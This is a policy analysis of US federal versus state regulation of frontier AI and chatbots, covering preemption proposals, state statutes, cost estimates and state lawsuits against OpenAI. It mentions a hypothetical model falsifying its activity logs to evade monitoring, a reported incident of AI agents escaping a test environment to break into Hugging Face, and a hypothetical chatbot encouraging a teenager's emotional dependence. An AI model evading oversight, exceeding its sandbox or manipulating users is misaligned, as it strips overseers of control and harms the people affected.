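OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes "reverse federalism," in which Congress would adopt as national law the basic duties that California, New York and Illinois worked out first. The federal law would require safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and would give a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body. It would also preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks." States could still legislate on youth protection, electricity and the environment, and AI education.

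On catastrophic risk, this is a ceiling. It would be fairly high at first, because OpenAI describes the three state laws as a foundation and not the endpoint, and opposes blanket legal immunity. But any later improvement would have to come from Congress.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urged states on July 15 to pass matching laws that would create a de facto national standard until Congress acts. He warned against "policy creep" and argued that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. He called Obernolte and Trahan's work, then still a discussion draft, a productive step. OpenAI can therefore support matching state laws while still wanting Congress to override the others.

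Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, assessed the feasibility of OpenAI's plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup that borrows the blueprint's title. Khan (2026) found that the plan specifies preemption far more fully than the measurements on which its other duties depend. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined. Khan cites as a warning a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

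She worries about the order of events, because Congress can displace state law in a day but building a testing agency takes years. In June the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put CAISI's appropriation at $15 million a year. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An underfunded CAISI would miss many deadlines, and by then the states could no longer step in.

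The FRONTIER Act carries a smaller version of this risk. Its framework and audit duties begin a year after enactment at the earliest, and the very largest developers do not need an independent verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one able to do the work. If the Act preempted weaker state laws on the day of enactment, SB 53's framework requirement, which already binds developers, could disappear a year before its federal replacement took effect. ARI's condition should prevent this, because a federal duty cannot be as protective as a state duty until it takes effect. Congress could also delay preemption until the federal duties begin.

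Anthropic published a framework eight days after OpenAI. As Khan describes it, the company proposes testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. That makes a ceiling easier to defend, since the states would be ceding authority to a regulator that can stop a dangerous release. Google has also published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI.

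The companies have signed something milder. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on AI regulation that relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits. It did not preempt any state law.

### Does a floor leave the patchwork in place?

A federal floor is a problem for the industry because it displaces weak state rules, which companies seldom complain about, and leaves the strict ones in place. Any state can also add more strict rules. Broadband Breakfast has asked whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. Schruers did not answer that directly at the December panel, but his test was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not," and he wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states.

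Butler replied that Congress should achieve consistency by finding the strongest state protections and matching them in federal law. States would then have little to add, and ordinary conflict preemption could deal with any direct contradiction between state and federal rules.

The first half of his answer is persuasive for existing laws. The three frontier statutes already resemble one another, and a federal law with New York's deadline and Illinois's audits would leave few differences among them. The second half is weaker, because conflict preemption would remove very few of the rules states might add later. If federal law required a report within 72 hours and Utah required one within 24, a developer could obey both, so both would normally stand. The same would be true if ten states each required a different report format.

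Fiefia opposes broad preemption, but his position is closer to the industry's than that suggests. He told the panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Yet his bill covers catastrophic risk, presumably because Congress has not acted.

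Congress could address part of the industry's objection without imposing a ceiling. It could let states set shorter deadlines or ask for more information, but require them to accept the federal form and definition of an incident. A developer would then write one report and send it sooner to states with shorter deadlines. States would lose the power to define new kinds of incident, which could matter if models failed in ways Congress had not foreseen.

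## Uniformity: what differing state rules cost and which arrangement reduces them

Supporters of a dual charter and supporters of a federal ceiling share an argument: a company with a nationwide product should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. The argument has four premises:

1. State AI laws differ.
2. The differences are costly.
3. A developer cannot build a separate model for each state.
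4. A single set of rules would be better.

Each premise is true of some laws, but all four are true of only a few. State laws on frontier models barely differ. Chatbot laws differ more, but they mostly govern features that a company can change from state to state.

### Three similar laws on frontier models

The California, New York and Illinois statutes share their main definitions, and their ten-item lists of what a safety framework must cover are almost identical. The table draws on the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the text from the Illinois General Assembly.

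| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
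| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawyers disagree about how much the differences matter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws use "the same core regulatory template." *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard" and points to its 72-hour deadline. New York officials made both claims in one announcement, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Governor Kathy Hochul praised a "unified benchmark" with California, while Assemblymember Alex Bores said the bill went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways."

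Davis Wright Tremaine has the stronger argument, because a developer can satisfy the looser rules by obeying the strictest one and can use one safety framework in all three states.

The remaining burden is mostly paperwork, and it is minor for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois each charge large developers a share of the state's program costs. All three states also require large developers to summarize the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, or twelve filings a year in total. California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule, but New York's regulator has set quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

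### One incident in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, May 1, 2028, engineers at a large developer find evidence that a model has been falsifying its activity logs to escape monitoring. The falsification occurred outside testing and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though nobody has been hurt. All three states count this as a critical safety incident. The engineers confirm their suspicion at 9 a.m. on Friday, May 5.

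- In Illinois, the clock starts when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief. If it had them on Monday, its report is due at the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general's office by 9 a.m. on Thursday, May 4.
- In New York, the company has 72 hours from a reasonable belief "or" from a determination that an incident occurred. A cautious company would report by Thursday. One that waited for confirmation could argue that it had until Monday, May 8.
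- In California, the company has 15 days from discovering the incident. That means May 16, or May 20 if discovery requires confirmation.

The company could write one report and send it to all four offices by Thursday morning. Each state's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. (An analysis by CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, but the enacted law sets 72 hours.)

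If the company told nobody, it could owe up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. A company that had already violated all three laws could owe $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states, for a total of $7 million. A large developer would probably worry more about its reputation than about fines this low.

Illinois's audit would add to the company's costs, but New York and California would benefit from it without writing their own rules. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report on its website, where officials in both states can read it.

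### Chatbot rules differ more

New York has regulated AI companions since 2025, and in October 2026 Governor Hochul signed a second law, on chatbots and minors. The new law restricts flattering or emotionally manipulative responses and takes effect on June 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A month later, most of California's Adam's Law begins to apply, including a default limit of two hours a day on children's use.

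A company can obey both laws by doing everything that either one requires, but this is more burdensome than meeting the earliest of three reporting deadlines. If it applied California's limit nationwide, young users would spend less time on its product even in states that don't require one. It therefore has a reason to build a separate version for California.

States could also define AI products differently, as CCIA's Matt Schruers warned at the December panel that Keith covered. California's definition of a companion chatbot may include a general assistant, while another state's might cover only products marketed as companions. Lawyers would then have to classify the same chatbot again in each state, and this extra work would not make children safer.

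Direct contradictions, such as the one Schruers described over age checks, are less common but harder to solve. Suppose one state required companies to keep proof of each age check for a year, while another required them to delete it immediately. A company could not do both for the same user, so it would have to sort users by state, which might mean collecting more information about them. Conflict preemption would not help unless Congress had legislated on the point.

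### The $600 billion estimate

In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

The $600 billion consists of $561 billion in additional federal tax revenue and $39 billion in savings on government contracts, so it is not an estimate of what companies spend on complying with state laws.

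Wagener calculates the tax revenue in three steps:

1. He takes a projection from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) that AI will raise gross domestic product (GDP) by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $659 billion in that year.
2. He credits the entire increase to preemption. His comparison case, without preemption, includes no growth from AI at all.
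3. He multiplies the added GDP in each year by 17.3 percent, the usual federal share, and adds up the results.

The second step is a serious error. Wagener writes only that AI adoption would probably slow without preemption, not that it would stop. If state laws prevented a tenth of the growth, the same arithmetic would give about $56 billion. Penn Wharton's own very preliminary estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. Deficits depend on spending as well as revenue, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but it is implausible that preemption alone would raise more than AI as a whole is estimated to save.

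Wagener's estimate of the contract savings assumes that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would increase its use among professional-services contractors by 20 percent. Together these produce a 3 percent gain on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts. He offers no evidence for the 20 percent, and he also assumes that contractors would pass on all their savings.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The estimate more than doubled mainly because he replaced a flat annual GDP gain of $120 billion with one that rises to $659 billion.

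### Counting bills and costs

The later CCIA analysis also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of bills is growing. Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* (2026) counts more than 700 in 2024 and more than 1,000 in 2025. But CCIA's data stop at July 10, 2025, so its count of enacted laws omits SB 53, SB 243 and the RAISE Act, which became law later that year and are the state laws that matter most to a frontier developer with a chatbot.

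The number of laws is also a poor measure of their burden. By CCIA's count, Texas enacted twelve AI laws and California three, yet the industry complains far more about California. Wagener predicts that each state could pass two or three laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws," but he does not name two existing laws that a company cannot obey at once.

Other business groups offer evidence that businesses worry about differing state rules, but not of what the differences cost. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. He also cites a projection that one California privacy rule on algorithms will cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. That figure measures the cost of a strict rule, not of differences among state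 rules. If Congress adopted the same rule nationwide, businesses would pay more even though the rule would be uniform.

Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on safety work that California, New York and Illinois all require, $1 million on Illinois's audit and $200,000 on duplicate filings. A federal law that kept the audit and replaced the three sets of filings with one could save at most $200,000. If the law also dropped the audit, it could save up to $1.2 million, but $1 million of that would come from weaker oversight. A useful study would measure the cost of the duplicate work alone, but neither the CCIA estimate nor the Chamber's figures do so.

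Schruers argues that small businesses suffer most from differing rules and may leave some states altogether. This is plausible, since a legal review costs a company with ten employees about as much as one with ten thousand. But the argument concerns chatbot laws and laws on the use of AI. The frontier laws cover very few companies of any size. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the 10^26 threshold, all from OpenAI and xAI. That is probably an undercount, because New York expects Anthropic to register too.

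### One model or fifty

A developer can meet all of its duties under the California and New York frontier laws with one model. CCIA warns that a firm "could have to certify one model for California and another for New York," but neither law requires that.

Whether a company can adapt to one state's rule depends on what it would have to change.

| Rule | What the company changes | Can it vary by state? |
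|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A document on its website | It has no need to |
| Remind minors to take breaks | The app | Yes |
| Check users' ages | The sign-up process | Yes |
| Refer suicidal users to a crisis line | Filters and the model's standing instructions | Yes |
| Avoid flattering children | Instructions, or further training if those fail | Partly |
| Keep certain data out of training | The original training run | Only by training another model |

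Varying a product by state creates work for a company even when the changes themselves are easy to make. The company has to know which state each user is in, which is difficult when people travel or hide their location. It must also test every version. If a developer fine-tuned a separate model for each state, the frontier laws could require a new transparency report for each substantially modified version.

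The last row describes a hypothetical rule, since California's AB 2013 requires only disclosure of training data. If one state required a training method that another prohibited, a developer would have to train two models or leave one of the states. That possibility supports federal rules on training more strongly than the burden of the current frontier laws does.

### Would a single rule be better?

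A single rule can be better or worse than the state laws it replaces. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents. That is much longer than the deadlines in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline was just as uniform and required faster reporting.

States also learn things that Congress would otherwise have to guess. CSIS describes how legislators in New York and California each put mandatory outside evaluation into their frontier bills and then removed it. Illinois kept its audit requirement, so from 2028 other governments will be able to see whether the audits find anything and what they cost. If Congress had imposed a national ceiling in 2025 modeled on SB 53, no state could have tested such a requirement.

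States can also adopt similar rules without Congress. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, adopting California's thresholds and several of its definitions. But this similarity may not last. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. New York's regulator can write new rules, and Illinois's agency must start suggesting changes by 2029. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and New York did not, a developer could have to file reports in New York but not in California.

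### Uniform for whom?

A dual charter system gives each company uniform rules but can make the rules less uniform for users and state officials. Suppose five developers each take a charter from a different government. Each then follows one set of rules on the subjects its charter covers, wherever its users live. But someone in Ohio who uses all five products has a different set of protections for each, and Ohio's attorney general has to consult five charters to know what the companies owe Ohioans.

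The table compares this result with the other arrangements. For each arrangement, it shows how many sets of rules on the same subjects would apply to developers with users in all fifty states.

| Arrangement | One developer | A user of all five products | One state's enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law only, if every state acts differently | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Dual charter, five different grantors | 1 | 5 | 5 |
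| Dual charter, one grantor chosen by all five | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Federal floor that three states exceed in different ways | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Federal standard that is both floor and ceiling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Federal rules on development, state rules on use | 1 on development, up to 50 on use | 1 on each | 1 on each |

The 50 in the first row is a worst case, and the actual number for catastrophic risk is three. A dual charter might also produce less uniformity than the table shows. If a sixth developer declined a charter, a user of all six products would have six sets of protections.

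Competition among grantors makes the lack of uniformity worse for users, because protections vary more from one product to the next as more grantors win applicants. If all five developers chose the same grantor, everyone would have one set of rules, but that would end the competition Hodges and Cochrane want. A strong federal minimum would narrow the differences.

Parents rely on rough expectations, such as the belief that any chatbot in their state must stop a child after two hours, even if most users never read the law and chatbots already differ, as defenders of the charter could argue. Under five charters, parents would have to check each product. Unlike a parent, a developer can hire lawyers to compare fifty laws and spread the cost over millions of customers.

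A mandatory federal standard is the only arrangement in the table that guarantees one set of rules for everyone. A standard on catastrophic risk would be fairly easy to write because the three states already agree on so much, but for the same reason it would save developers little. A chatbot standard could save them more, but states disagree about what children need, so Congress would have to overrule some of them.

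Congress could remove some of the waste more simply by defining terms such as "frontier model" and "companion chatbot" and letting the states set companies' duties. If the states adopted the federal definitions, companies would have to classify each product only once. California's SB 53 already requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that is consistent with the law's purposes.

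## Accountability: who can act when a user is harmed

Uniform rules do little for someone whom a chatbot has harmed unless somebody can enforce them. A company is accountable when the people it harms, or officials who answer to those people, can make it pay or change what it does. Four questions test this for any division of authority:

1. Who writes the rule that the company has to follow?
2. Who can investigate, for example by demanding the company's records?
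3. Who can sue, and who receives the money?
4. Whom can voters remove if the rule is weak or nobody enforces it?

A Californian harmed by a chatbot today relies mostly on state law and state officials. The legislature wrote the main chatbot rules, the attorney general can subpoena and sue a company, and the injured user can sue separately. Californians elect the legislators and the attorney general. The Federal Trade Commission can also investigate and sue, but the president appoints its members.

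### The state suits against OpenAI

Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). It sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service offers humanlike companions. At least twelve states have since sued OpenAI. Florida was first, on June 1. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed together on October 14, and Texas, California and Oregon had also sued by mid-November.

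In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing that it could encourage self-harm, violence and compulsive use. Four of the ten counts rest on the state's consumer protection statute, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

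The consumer statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so the maximum total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 10,000 users, the maximum would be $100 million.

Florida brought even its children's privacy claim against OpenAI under state law. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lets state attorneys general sue in federal court over the collection of data from children under 13. Florida instead argues that violating the federal act is an unfair practice under Florida law, and it expressly disclaims every federal claim. That should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case from state to federal court.

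The eight October suits make similar accusations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The attorneys general still sued separately. According to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026), Iowa's Brenna Bird said this would let each state use its own consumer fraud law, and Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where there were more than 150 bills and most had not had a committee vote.

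Separate suits also let each state use its own laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Arkansas added claims under a state law on children's and teenagers' privacy. Montana used its general privacy law, which restricts design features that keep minors online longer. Iowa asked for higher penalties for harm to older residents. Arizona relied on consumer protection law alone, but used it to challenge ChatGPT's medical and legal advice as well as its treatment of teenagers.

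Texas sued under its own consumer protection statute. The announcement reprinted in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) repeats parts of Florida's complaint almost word for word.

Oregon is asking for the most money. It wants at least $2.035 billion, a figure based on the number of Oregon children who use ChatGPT or have access to it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The complaint cites a test of the version of ChatGPT for teenagers by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews children's media. The group entered more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and the chatbot offered no hotline or other source of help a quarter of the time.

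In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls OpenAI's way of testing models a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. The suit concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. People could be exposed to the risk from this testing without using a chatbot.

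### The private suits and OpenAI's response

Families and users have brought more than a dozen suits of their own. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). One of the groups, now called Tech Justice Law, filed four more on October 14, 2026. California's courts have combined many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding. A separate federal class action concerns the data OpenAI collected from children.

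The private suits matter because a state's victory may not compensate a particular family. Oregon is seeking compensation for injury to the state, and civil penalties normally go to the government, so parents who want to recover their own losses usually have to sue.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that its version of ChatGPT for teenagers limits exposure to self-harm and sexual content, that ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it, according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). An average gives little information about the heaviest users, whom most of these cases concern.

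OpenAI also said it wanted to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." It similarly complained that California's suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI is right that a judgment binds only the company that loses, but this is a better argument for legislation than against the suits. A legislature can write rules for everyone while courts decide what one company owes for harm it has already done.

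Hardly any of the states' claims depend on a law written for AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* cites Florida's case as support for the center's view that no law has an AI exemption. A federal statute that displaced only the state chatbot and frontier laws would therefore not affect most of these suits. One that displaced every state law as applied to AI could end them, including suits by states that have never passed an AI law.

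### Losing a rule and losing the power to enforce it

Congress can take power from a state in two ways. It can displace the state's rule, so there is nothing left to enforce, or it can leave the rule valid but bar state officials from enforcing it. The second is easier to miss because the state's statutes do not change.

The leading case on enforcement comes from banking. In January 2004, the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks from most state lending laws. A second rule, issued at the same time, dealt with the state laws that still applied. It generally barred states from bringing enforcement actions against national banks and left enforcement to the OCC.

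The next year, public mortgage data appeared to show that several national banks charged high interest rates to Black and Hispanic borrowers more often than to white ones. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked the banks for internal records to find out whether they had broken the state's law against discrimination in lending. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him. The dispute was over who could enforce New York's law, not whether national banks had to obey it.

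Federal law gives the OCC "visitorial powers" over national banks, an old term for a government's right to inspect and supervise a corporation. In Cuomo v. Clearing House Association (2009), five Supreme Court justices held that suing a bank is not an exercise of those powers, so a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law. But the attorney general may not demand the bank's records with his own subpoena. He has to file a suit first and then ask for documents under a judge's supervision. Congress wrote the states' right to sue into the Dodd-Frank Act a year later.

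Of the four powers, New York kept its rule and its right to sue but lost the power to investigate before suing. That loss would probably be more serious with chatbots. Spitzer could start from mortgage data that the banks had to publish, but conversations with a chatbot are private. Zweifel-Keegan says the states have limited evidence against OpenAI, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. An attorney general who had to sue before seeing any company records could act only on cases that were already known.

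Several governments are now using their investigative powers. Since June, a group of states led by New York and California has been examining ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. Iowa led 15 states in separately demanding information about the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on the day the eight states sued.

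A subpoena doesn't guarantee an answer. California served one on OpenAI in September, and the state's complaint says the company replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. California could still ask a judge to enforce its subpoena, an option a state without subpoena power wouldn't have.

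*Cuomo* interprets a banking statute rather than the Constitution, so Congress could make the grantor of an AI charter its only enforcer if it said so clearly. The failed 2025 moratorium was written as a limit on enforcement. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, which reprints the text and opposes the measure, argues that the ban would also have stopped wrongful death suits, because courts can treat an award of damages as a form of regulation.

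That reading is plausible, though the text doesn't require it. The moratorium exempted general laws that apply in the same way to other systems with comparable functions, and a state could have argued that negligence law qualified. But the drafters joined that exception to three others with "and," so a court could have required a law to meet all four conditions. One of them was that the law's main purpose be to help companies deploy AI, which negligence law would not satisfy.

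Hodges and Cochrane's dual charter proposal limits the rules that apply, but does not discuss whether other states could enforce the requirements that remain. Congress could let California's attorney general enforce a Texas charter's terms on behalf of Californians. California would still lose the power to choose the rules, but its residents would not have to rely on Texas to enforce them.

### Opting in to enforce federal law

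The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on catastrophic risk, makes a trade of this kind. States would lose some power to write rules on that subject and gain the power to enforce the federal ones. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would let each state attorney general decide whether to opt in. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes what would follow:

- The attorney general would receive developers' incident reports and the redacted results of their annual audits.
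- If a developer broke the act's reporting, audit or verification rules, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.
- The U.S. attorney general could seek the same penalties, so enforcement would not depend on either office alone.

If a large developer delivered a required audit 30 days late and a court treated that as one violation lasting 30 days, the maximum federal penalty would be $30 million. New York's law allows at most $1 million for a first violation, so an attorney general there who opted in could gain access to a much larger penalty than the state would lose.

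The larger benefit is that states could enforce federal law when the federal government chose not to. A president friendly to the industry could tell the Justice Department to leave developers alone but could not give that order to the attorney general of New York. Critics of the bill can answer that fifty state enforcers may interpret the same federal law differently, which would bring back some of the inconsistency Congress meant to remove. Federal rules on what a safety framework must contain would reduce that danger. Congress should also specify whether ten attorneys general could each collect a full penalty for the same late audit.

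Opting in would not help most people harmed by a chatbot, because the federal duties concern catastrophic risk. An attorney general who enforces those duties would gain no new claim over a teenager's injury, for example. Such cases would continue under the general laws and the laws protecting minors that the bill preserves. The secretary of commerce would keep the emergency power to suspend a dangerous model, so a state could punish a developer for a missing report but could not use the act to stop the model.

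### One teenager under five arrangements

Suppose that in September 2027, once Adam's Law is fully in force, a 16-year-old in Sacramento has been talking to a companion chatbot every night for four months. It tells her it understands her better than her friends do and urges her to confide in it instead of them. When she mentions suicide, it gives her a crisis line number but otherwise continues as before. She injures herself and survives, and her parents owe $150,000 in medical bills. The developer had advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers.

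California requires developers to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. If the Texas charter, the federal charter and any federal statute cover child safety but require only that a chatbot give the crisis-line number, which this one did, the developer may have broken only California's rule.

| Arrangement | Rule on emotional reliance | Who can sue over her injury | Whom Californians can vote out |
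|---|---|---|---|
| No charter | California's | Her family and California prosecutors | The state officials who wrote and enforce the rule |
| Texas charter | None | Her family, if the charter leaves negligence claims alone | Members of Congress, but no Texas official |
| Federal charter | None | Her family, if the charter leaves negligence claims alone | Members of Congress and the president |
| Federal ceiling | None | Her family, if the statute leaves negligence claims alone | Members of Congress and the president |
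| Federal floor | California's | Her family and California prosecutors | The responsible state and federal officials |

The table leaves out the advertising. In every case, California's attorney general could sue over it under the state's general consumer law unless Congress displaced that law too.

#### No charter

The family could seek its actual losses under Adam's Law and also sue for negligence. A public prosecutor could seek up to $15,000 for an intentional violation affecting this one child. The case would probably depend on what counts as "reasonable measures." The developer might show that it carefully trained the model to avoid such replies but that the training failed. A court would then have to decide whether the developer should also have monitored or limited long conversations.

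#### A Texas charter

The developer has met the terms that apply to it, so the family loses its claim under Adam's Law. Whether the family keeps a negligence claim depends on the liability protection attached to the charter, which Hodges and Cochrane leave undefined. The developer could also argue that its advertising falls under transparency, which the charter also covers, and that California therefore cannot challenge its statement that the product was safe.

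Texas officials could not help much either, because nobody would have broken the Texas rules. They could act if the chatbot had failed to give the crisis-line number, but Congress would need to make them responsible for users in other states. Texas's suit against OpenAI shows that a state that might attract developers can also enforce its laws aggressively. But Paxton announced it as a suit to protect Texans and brought it under the state's general consumer law. If charters protected companies from claims by attorneys general as well as private claims, a chartered developer might escape even that suit.

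#### A federal charter

The rule is just as weak on these facts, but Californians have some say over the people who wrote it. They elect 52 of the 435 members of the House and help choose the president, while they elect nobody in the Texas government. Their influence is still indirect, because a senator who wants a federal agency to be stricter usually has to persuade its leaders or get a law through Congress.

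If Congress copied the banking statute, *Cuomo* would let California sue the developer under any state law that the charter left in place, though the attorney general probably could not demand records before suing. California could not sue at all, even over the advertising, if Congress made the federal agency that grants the charter the sole enforcer.

#### A federal ceiling

Every developer has the same duty, with or without a charter, and California cannot add to it. The family's negligence claim could depend on the statute's wording. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court interpreted a law that bars states from imposing medical device "requirements" that differ from federal ones. A catheter had burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Court held that a negligence claim would impose such a requirement, so the patient could not sue over a design that federal regulators had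 approved.

If Congress used similar wording for chatbots, the developer could argue that the parents are asking a jury to require more than a crisis-line number. A sentence in the statute preserving common-law claims would help the family, though courts have sometimes held that a claim conflicts with federal law despite such a sentence. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and have the statute tell courts to resolve any ambiguity in favor of state authority. The FRONTIER Act preserves state laws that protect minors, so it is not this kind of ceiling.

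#### A federal floor

Adam's Law stays in force because it requires more than the federal rule, so the family is in the same position as if the developer had no charter. Remedies pose a drafting problem. Suppose the federal law gave injured children at least $5,000 each, while California allowed only their actual losses. California's duty would be stricter but its remedy could be smaller, so a developer might dispute whether the state law was more protective. Congress could avoid this by letting the family use the stricter duty and whichever remedy is larger.

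A federal floor would make more difference to a teenager in a state with no chatbot law. She would gain a federal rule, but if Congress let only a federal agency enforce it, neither her family nor her state's attorney general could sue under it.

### Several enforcers and shared blame

The case for divided authority is that one enforcer can catch what another misses. If three agencies each had an independent 40 percent chance of discovering a violation, at least one would discover it 78 percent of the time. If all three relied on the same tip, their combined chance would still be 40 percent.

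The suits against OpenAI are only partly independent checks. Eight of the complaints share lawyers, evidence and identical passages. But California examined the company's testing of agents, Montana examined its use of children's data, and Oregon relied partly on tests by an outside group. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, while those of California and Oregon are Democrats, so a company would also find it hard to escape scrutiny by winning over one party.

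Leaders of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors warn in American Banker's *The Supreme Court should confirm limits on the OCC's preemption powers* that a uniform national system would spread federal mistakes to all 50 states. They have an interest in keeping their own authority, but the OCC's mortgage rule supports their argument because it weakened protection in every state with a strict lending law.

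The mortgage crisis also supports the opposite case, because each level of government could blame the other with some justification, and voters could not easily tell whom to punish. A dual charter could make this problem worse. If a chartered chatbot harmed a child in Sacramento, Texas could say its charter met the federal minimum, Congress could say Texas was responsible for supervision, and California officials could say they had no power to intervene.

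Voters can judge officials more easily when one office is clearly responsible for a job. In November 2026 Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, three states that had just sued OpenAI. The new attorneys general will inherit those suits and can pursue, settle or drop them, and voters in each state will know who made the decision.

### When one state's lawsuit affects everyone

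A state can also change a product for people who cannot vote there, even without passing a law. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Most of the people affected by such a settlement are represented in the negotiations by an elected official if nearly every state takes part, but not if one state acts alone.

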